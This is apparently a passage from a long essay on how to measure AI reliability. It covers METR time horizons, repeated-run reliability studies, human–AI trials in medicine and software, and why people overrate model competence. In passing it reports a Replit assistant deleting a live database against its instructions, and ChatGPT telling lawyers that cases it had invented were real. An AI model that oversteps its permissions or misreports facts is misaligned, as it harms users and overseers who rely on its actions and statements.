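A 50% chance of success is rarely enough for real work, so METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For GPT-5, METR originally measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. (The longer 50% figure in the table comes from the later set of tasks.) Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires giving the model tasks about five and a half times shorter.

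These two horizons determine the whole curve. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.39 / 1.70 ≈ 0.81

For 99% success, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/99. Solving for t with the slope above gives a horizon of about 29 seconds:

| Required success rate | Longest task, according to GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
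| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | under 2 seconds |

The last two rows show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, but their exact numbers are too uncertain to plan around. They depend on the shape of a curve far from the 50% and 80% points used to fit it. A normal distribution can fit the same two points, yet it puts the 99% horizon at about 75 seconds, more than twice the figure in the table.

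*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. It reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's curve predicts 97% success on two-minute tasks. If those tasks are almost as hard for it as 25-minute ones, the true figure would be much closer to 80%, and an insurer that split the work into small pieces would gain little reliability.

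The human times may be partly responsible. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some tasks in that range may therefore take longer because their instructions are longer, rather than because the problem is harder.

Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model scores 98% and has no 99% horizon. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon partly because of this sensitivity and partly because it would need many more very short tasks. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of progress, but the insurer would still have to measure how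 often the model fails on its claims.

### Are the tasks realistic?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers, partly because the tasks are contrived. He cites METR's own paper, where METR acknowledges that a program can score every task, that no task involves other agents, that the environment mostly changes only when the agent acts, and that very few tasks penalize a single mistake. METR also rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share the awkward features of real work. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

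He also objects to how METR measured the time people took on tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. A "five-hour" task might therefore take an expert in that code an hour or less.

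METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and says a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also says models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result. But it thinks the trend holds. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and METR reports similar exponential growth in these areas, from very different starting points. METR also argued in its original paper that even a tenfold error in the horizons would only delay the arrival of agents that can do days or weeks of software work.

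Witkin replies that the errors may differ in size between short and long tasks, which would distort the trend as well. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis removes some of this worry, but METR's public data can't rule out, for example, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. This bias could change the doubling time.

I see no good reason to discard the graph, as Witkin proposes, but he has a strong objection to reading the horizons literally, and OpenAI's figures support it. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. So at OpenAI, the 50% horizon for real research was around two or three hours in November, when METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Naam gives a ratio that implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Together, these two horizons suggest a slope of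 about 0.6, flatter than GPT-5's 0.81 on METR's tasks. The slope is rough because the figures come from separate analyses, but a flatter slope would mean that shortening tasks improves reliability less in real work than on the benchmark.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on those that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America. For a dependable system, though, the most important item on METR's list may be that a single mistake rarely causes an agent to fail its tasks. The agent can break something, notice, and try again until the tests pass, but it can't take back a refusal it has emailed to a customer.

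### Measuring reliability directly

Running the same task many times, under slightly different conditions, gives a more direct measure of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models this way, all released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and divided it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety (how much damage failures do).

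The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them. They also took 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 that earlier researchers had found faulty. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the names and formats that the agent's tools used, and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

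Consistency was low for every model. Agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output wherever a model allowed it. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, which made their costs hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

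In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but surprisingly, many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" could get a different result. The newest models were modestly better at this.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 80% of the time when it says 80%. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination means that the model is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. The insurer needs discrimination more. A model that reports 90% confidence on every claim and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't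 help the staff choose which claims to check.

On tau-bench, recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide one catastrophe among 99 harmless runs. They mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. A benchmark that counted only failures would score that run zero, the same as a run that failed because of a misspelt file name.

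Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, and more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers conclude that more capable models won't automatically be more dependable.

That conclusion needs care because of how they score consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An old model that always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest would have a perfect consistency of 1. A new model that always succeeds on 70% and succeeds half the time on the other 30% would have a consistency of only 0.7. Yet the new model would be more dependable, since it would succeed five times out of five on about 71% of the tasks, against 30% for the old one. Small models may score well on consistency partly because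 they fail the same tasks every time.

So slow growth in this score doesn't mean that the share of work a model does dependably has grown slowly. The share of tasks on which all k runs succeed is a better measure of that, and it gives no credit for consistent failure. The rewording and discrimination measures don't give such credit either, so this objection doesn't apply to their results, which are more worrying for anyone who plans to let an agent act alone.

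The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and used a language model to judge safety violations. Stronger models have come out since, but the study is still among the few attempts to measure all this at once. In *New Paper*, a post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose another set of statistical measures for how much an agent's answers and sequence of actions change when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning.

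### How many runs it takes to rule out rare failures

Suppose the insurer tests its model on 3,000 representative claims, and the model now settles all of them correctly. The insurer might naturally conclude that the model practically never fails.

If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The perfect result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year could still face up to 200 failures. In general, n runs without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n:

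| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours in American aviation, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 on dangerous failures in the strictest class of an industrial safety standard. No test of whole runs could establish the aviation figure in advance. Engineers have to argue for it from the system's design and the known failure rates of its parts, and nobody can yet analyze a language model that way.

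Most benchmarks are far too small to measure rare failures. A model that got all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified right could still fail 1 time in 170, and one that got the 26 tau-bench tasks right could still fail 11% of the time. Running those 26 tasks a hundred times each would show how consistently the model does them, but not how it would handle 2,600 different customers.

The result also depends on whether the 3,000 claims are representative. If they come from a quiet spring, they are a poor guide to how the model will perform in the week after a flood. The sample will contain few of the special cases in what Rodney Brooks calls the long tail, and a type of claim that turns up once in 10,000 will probably be missing. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, the insurer can't rely on the old result, because the new version may fail on different claims.

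But an insurer doesn't need the same assurance about every kind of failure. It could let the model pay claims of up to £500 without human review and send larger claims and all refusals to a person. If the model failed on 1 in 1,000 of the small payments, the insurer would lose at most 50p per claim on average, and 3,000 test claims are enough to support a failure rate that low.

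## What changes when people use the system

When an insurer sends all refusals and large claims to its staff, the outcome depends on the model, on what the customer told it, and on what the staff do with its verdict. Most benchmarks leave out the customer and the staff, because the question supplies the facts and the grader marks the model's answer as it stands.

### What a person adds or takes away

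Brooks's second law of AI is that most successful deployments involve a person, often the user, whose intelligence makes up for the system's shortcomings. A search engine doesn't have to be right first time, because the user picks from a page of results. A robot vacuum cleaner has a handle so that its owner can lift it out when it gets stuck.

Companies sometimes hide the people who help run an automated system, so anyone who judges the system by its results is partly judging those people's work. Brooks wrote in 2024 that both large driverless-car services in San Francisco had remote staff who helped the cars every couple of minutes. A chain of shops without checkouts depended on workers in India, who spent an hour or more per customer watching video to identify what was in the basket.

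But a person can also make the results worse. Let m be the chance that the insurer's model reaches the right verdict, a the share of right verdicts that the staff accept, and r the share of wrong ones that they correct. Then

joint success = m × a + (1 − m) × r

With a model that is right 86% of the time, three reviewers would get quite different results:

| Reviewer | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts corrected | Joint success |
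|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| Careful | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Distrustful | 80% | 50% | 76% |

As a model becomes more accurate, a human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to overrule by mistake. If the model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects every error but wrongly overrules 1 in 100 of the correct verdicts will be about as accurate as the model alone.

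The formula also takes m as given, when m itself falls if customers leave out facts that the model needs.

### The public and medical chatbots

An Oxford-led trial measured what is lost when people describe a problem to a model and when they use its answer. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

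The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, on average, and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which puts its success rate at a little under half.

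A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The success rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the model's answers to the full scenario and its replies to participants, and by at least another 34 between those replies and the participants' final answers.

Part of the first loss came from what users typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message left out some of the facts the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

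The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A model also told someone in Britain to call Australia's emergency number. But some users noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them, as Brooks's law would predict.

The second loss arose because users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

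The drop from 94.9% probably makes the harm look somewhat worse than it was. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing the level of care doesn't have this problem, and the gap between models and users was much smaller there. That choice also matters most to a patient. The models alone got it wrong over 40% of the time, so they wouldn't have been safe to rely on even with perfect communication.

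### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

The researchers then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

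Simulated patients can hold a conversation, but they did not reproduce the human participants' results. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult the three models in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. Their choices of care were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

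The simulator didn't identify the scenarios that people would find difficult, so an evaluator couldn't correct its optimistic scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. For choosing care, a 10-point rise in the simulated score went with a rise of only 2 to 3 points among real users. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. This is probably because a language model given a written case passes on the details that matter, whereas people forget some and don't realise that others are important.

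The participants were also acting as patients, not ill or frightened themselves, and they earned £2.25 whatever they answered. Patients with real symptoms might take more care, or they might panic. Bean and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2025, but the conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind. Current models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. The trial doesn't show how well people would do with them, and higher exam scores wouldn't show this either, since the older models' scores were such a poor guide to how well people did with those models.

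### Trials that found a benefit

Several newer trials have had better results, usually with a design that avoided one of the losses in the Oxford trial. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA on 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviews patients before they see a specialist, so they don't have to know which symptoms to mention. It then sends a report to the specialist, so the patients don't have to judge its suggestions either.

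Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the PreA chatbot (3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 without it), but patients spent about three and a half minutes using it, so their total time went up. Patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor, and the results were about the same whether or not staff helped them use it. Doctors rated its reports at 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 in the control group, but the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial shows that the chatbot saved doctors' time, which is valuable in a crowded hospital, but its main outcomes didn't include whether patients got better.

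PreA ran on one of OpenAI's small "mini" models, so its advantage over the chatbots in the Oxford trial is unlikely to come from greater medical knowledge. Its designers had worked with patients, nurses and doctors on how it should conduct the interview. In a related trial, reported in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 2,113 people in China the same chatbot and showed about half of them short videos on how to use it, for example how to start a conversation. Those who had seen the videos wrote more and showed a better understanding of their health needs, scoring 2.95 on average, compared with 2.34 for the others. Both groups used the same model, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted this difference. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

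Users with some training may also get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed cases of rheumatic disease. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% succeeded with the model and nobody did without it. The students could describe a case in medical terms but didn't know these diseases well, so the model supplied the knowledge they lacked. The Oxford participants dealt with common conditions, which they could look up easily, but had no medical training to help them judge the answers.

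*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that leads people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The study, offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app, found that people who used the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive. All three systems were about equally safe, so a test of medical safety alone would not have shown the improvement.

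### Advice that professionals ignore

Professionals can also fail to use good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years' training and provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without a language model that checked their notes and flagged possible problems.

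Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The model may therefore have helped a little, or not at all. However, an expert panel judged that it improved the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans.

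The panel also examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts. It considered the model's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the officers' decision on whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%. In terms of the earlier formula, *m* was high and *a* was low. A more accurate model would have done little to raise *a*, though a more persuasive alert or better training might have.

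The opposite error, accepting bad advice, is more visible when it reaches a court. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* includes in its collection a New York case in which lawyers relied on six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases existed, and it said they did.

Advice can also affect people other than the user. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, in which patients were randomly offered a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually gave warnings about medicines, adding cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a bad prescription is riskier for them than an unnecessary test.

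Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share given a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share tested rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of them used it. If the offer didn't affect the others, then among those who used the chatbot, prescriptions fell by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17) and tests rose by about 16. These patients were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

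It is unclear whether this is good or bad. Overprescribing is a well-documented problem in China, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. Even if each of the chatbot's cautions were graded correct on a medical exam, the score would not show that hospitals would end up doing more tests.

### Developers who felt faster

Benchmark scores failed to predict whether people would make better decisions in medicine or work faster in software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could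 use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Given the margin of error, the slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but the developers were clearly wrong to think AI had saved them time.

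Scores at the time gave no warning of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on programming benchmarks, and its time horizon was about an hour. One might expect such a tool to save time on one-hour jobs, but a simple calculation shows how it could fail to. Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes by hand. Instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work takes c minutes, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the developer does the task by hand after all. The average time with AI is then

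c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if p is greater than c/T. If a task takes 90 minutes by hand and c is 30, the AI has to produce usable work more than a third of the time. At p = 50%, the developer saves 15 minutes, but at p = 20% they lose 12.

Both numbers were probably unfavourable for these developers. They knew their code well, which made T small, and they had high standards, which made p lower than on a benchmark that only runs tests. Two of the paper's observations, highlighted in notes at vale.rocks (2025), fit this explanation. Developers found AI much less helpful on problems where they were experts, and the tools did worse in complex code. One participant, who describes the experience at domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. A developer new to such a project would have a much larger T and might have saved time with the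 same tool.

### The 2026 update

The 19% slowdown, still widely quoted, applies to experts using early-2025 tools on their own code. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original study.

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
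|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, because AI had become so useful that people didn't want to work without it. Some developers refused to take part, even though METR offered them $50 an hour for work they chose themselves. The first study had paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

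An experiment can miss much of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI cuts working time by 10% on tasks that make up 60% of the work, and by 50% on the rest. The true saving is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. If developers hold back all the tasks with the larger saving, the measured saving is only 10%.

The pseudonymous writer TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in METR's data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up, and they can't be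 checked because the data contain nothing about the missing tasks.

Measuring time also became harder. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of task when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

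Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks, but respondents may again misjudge time. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025, which was during the period when the first experiment measured a slowdown (METR, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because value isn't the same as speed and the participants were different. However, METR's own staff, who knew about that experiment, gave lower estimates than any other group.

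Time horizons have grown so much since the first experiment that p in the calculation above must have risen a lot, so the old slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. But c may have changed too, because a developer needs longer to check a day's worth of code than an hour's worth, and the time horizon doesn't include checking.

### Measuring utility

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, which appeared in May 2026, argues that evaluators should measure what happens to people instead of the quality of a model's output. It defines the utility of a system as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

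utility = capability after − capability before

"Before" can mean either the person's ability before they ever used the system or their ability without it today, and the choice can greatly change how much the system appears to help. Suppose the insurer's staff settle 85% of claims correctly on their own. After a year with the model, they settle 92% correctly with it but only 80% without it. The model adds 12 points compared with their unaided work today, but only 7 compared with a year ago, because the other 5 make up for skill the staff have lost.

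The paper attributes the gap between benchmarks and utility to three recurring failures:

- **Proxy displacement.** Evaluators measure something convenient in place of what they care about. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, produced code with security vulnerabilities in about 40% of cases, which tests of whether the code works don't detect.
- **Temporal collapse.** Evaluators treat a result obtained today, with AI help, as a lasting one. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms after two or three weeks, but evidence of a benefit at longer follow-up is weak.
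- **Distributional concealment.** A good average hides bad results for some groups. A widely used American algorithm gave Black and white patients the same risk score when the Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses.

The paper's title is about generative AI, but the cases support a narrower claim. At least ten of the 28 concern other kinds of software, including the algorithm above, an essay grader, heart-monitor alarms and a score for predicting reoffending. In another case, the paper infers from memory experiments from 2006 and 2011 that AI-written study summaries would plausibly harm learning. According to the main text, a prediction system missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet the appendix describes its performance as "high or reasonable".

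The randomised trials are better evidence because they compare people with and without a system, though their results are mixed. They strongly support the paper's main conclusion that a good benchmark result isn't enough to show that a system is useful. They give weaker support to its claim that a good result is necessary. For example, PreA saved doctors' time with a small model, because its job was mostly to ask sensible questions and write down the answers.

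Measuring utility costs much more than running a benchmark, according to the paper. One remedy it proposes is to simulate users with language models, but it cautions that a simulated user may have the same blind spots as the system under test. It therefore recommends calibrating simulators against data from real deployments before trusting them. Without that calibration, a hospital relying on the Oxford trial's simulated patients would have expected about 61% of users to name a relevant condition, when barely a third of them did.

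## Why observers infer general competence from one performance

People who use a model also form an opinion of what else it could do. The insurer's managers have watched their model settle motor claims for months, and one of them proposes giving it liability claims, which depend on who was at fault rather than on what a repair costs. The managers have no results on liability claims, only an impression that the model is competent, and Brooks's first law of AI predicts that this impression is much too favourable.

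### Brooks's argument

Brooks has argued this for over a decade, changing his examples as the technology changed. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), his main example was chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher rankings than any human had ever reached. Brooks agreed that the programs performed well but did not consider them competent. A good human player can explain why a certain kind of move is strong and teach it to someone else. The programs picked moves by searching through huge numbers of continuations, so they could help a learner only by playing against them.

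Brooks included the same mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), a list of common forecasting errors. MIT Technology Review's adapted version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), starts with a case where the inference is sensible. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus.

If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, whether it is edible, and whether a three-month-old could play. An image-labelling program in 2017 could produce the same caption, but it could not answer any of these questions. It could only label more pictures. Brooks thought such programs were very useful to search engines, but that it was a mistake to credit them with everything a person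 who wrote the caption would know.

The argument has a simple statistical form. Someone who sees success at task X estimates the chance of success at task Y from experience with people:

estimate = share of people who can do Y, among those who can do X

To infer a machine's general competence from one performance, observers need to know what share of the machines that can do the task also have the related abilities. This share can differ a lot from the share among people, because people acquire related abilities together. For example, anyone who learns to recognise a game of Frisbee also learns that babies can't play it.

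The same rule can mislead in the other direction after a failure. With invented figures for the insurer, the two errors look like this:

| What the manager sees | Chance of handling liability claims, judged as for a person | Actual chance for a model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on motor claims | 95% | 60% | 35 points too high |
| A slip in simple addition | 10% | 50% | 40 points too low |

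Brooks's law covers only the first row. The size of the errors depends on how strongly machine abilities correlate, and the common factor across benchmarks suggests that they correlate considerably. It is therefore reasonable to infer some general competence from one success, though how much is disputed.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier criticised a related inference, the "first-step fallacy" of treating an early success in AI as the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. Dreyfus was objecting to forecasts about future systems, whereas Brooks's first law concerns the system being observed. For example, a manager might think that this year's model can't handle liability claims, but be sure that next year's will because this year's is so good with motor claims. That manager may be committing Dreyfus's fallacy without breaking Brooks's law. Brooks objected to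 such forecasts too, and in 2015 he compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives soon.

### What people infer from a single answer

According to psychologists, people judge machines this way because what they know about humans is the most readily available guide to an unfamiliar agent's behaviour. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) reviews this research and adds that AI experts have the same tendency as everyone else.

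Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this inference directly. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They didn't name the model, so participants were judging a hypothetical one.

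For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change how well people expected the other to be answered. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs where it did, and the program learnt, for example, that a correct answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what people expect in arithmetic. People therefore infer competence from one success only in areas that seem related, as Brooks's law says.

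But a model's success in one area may not carry over to another that people consider related. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics question. This led participants to expect more of it in basic arithmetic, but it then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of one footballer through a series of position swaps but lost track of another in an almost identical puzzle.

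Such misjudgements affect results because users decide what to give a model. Vafa and colleagues express a model's success in use as

success in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of its work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if it answers x correctly and 0 if not. This is the weighted average from the insurance example, except that the weights now depend on what the user believes about the model.

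A better model can then produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this, gives it only arithmetic problems, and gets 100% correct answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which hardly anyone would expect because people learn that first. Its user concludes that it can do mathematics, gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, and gets 67% correct answers.

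To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models from around 2023. They scored the match from 0 to 1 for users with different standards. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who insists on 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

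I find this reversal weak evidence for that conclusion. Scores at the 99% standard differ by at most 0.013, and each comes from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions. They also depend almost entirely on how much people distrust a model's wrong answers, regardless of how many it gives. Suppose GPT-4 gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and Alpaca 600, and users accept 63% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% of Alpaca's. They would still accept only 126 wrong answers from GPT-4, compared with 366 from Alpaca.

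The scores instead indicate that people could hardly tell where a model would succeed next after seeing it answer one random question. If GPT-4 got between 70% and 85% of the questions right, its two scores imply that people's confidence in its answers averaged between 60% and 65%, whether those answers were right or wrong.

More experience with AI may not correct this inference. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people still expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated after seeing evidence that they aren't. Even after months of using AI on their own work, the experienced developers wrongly believed that it had saved them time.

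### Tasks that look easy

People also judge an AI's performance on a task by how hard the task would be for a human. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this projection. They proposed that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, or its success on one humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. In their laboratory experiments, projection distorted participants' beliefs in predictable ways and could lead to poor decisions about whether to use the AI, because an AI that fails at something easy for people may still do well overall.

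A manager who has seen a model settle a difficult claim may stop checking its work on simple ones, expecting that anyone who can settle difficult claims can settle simple ones too.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined the tasks on which such expectations fail in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM family, all from 2020 to 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a text. For each question, they estimated how many out of 100 people would fail. They worded each task in 15 ways and classified each reply as correct, wrong or avoidant (giving no real answer).

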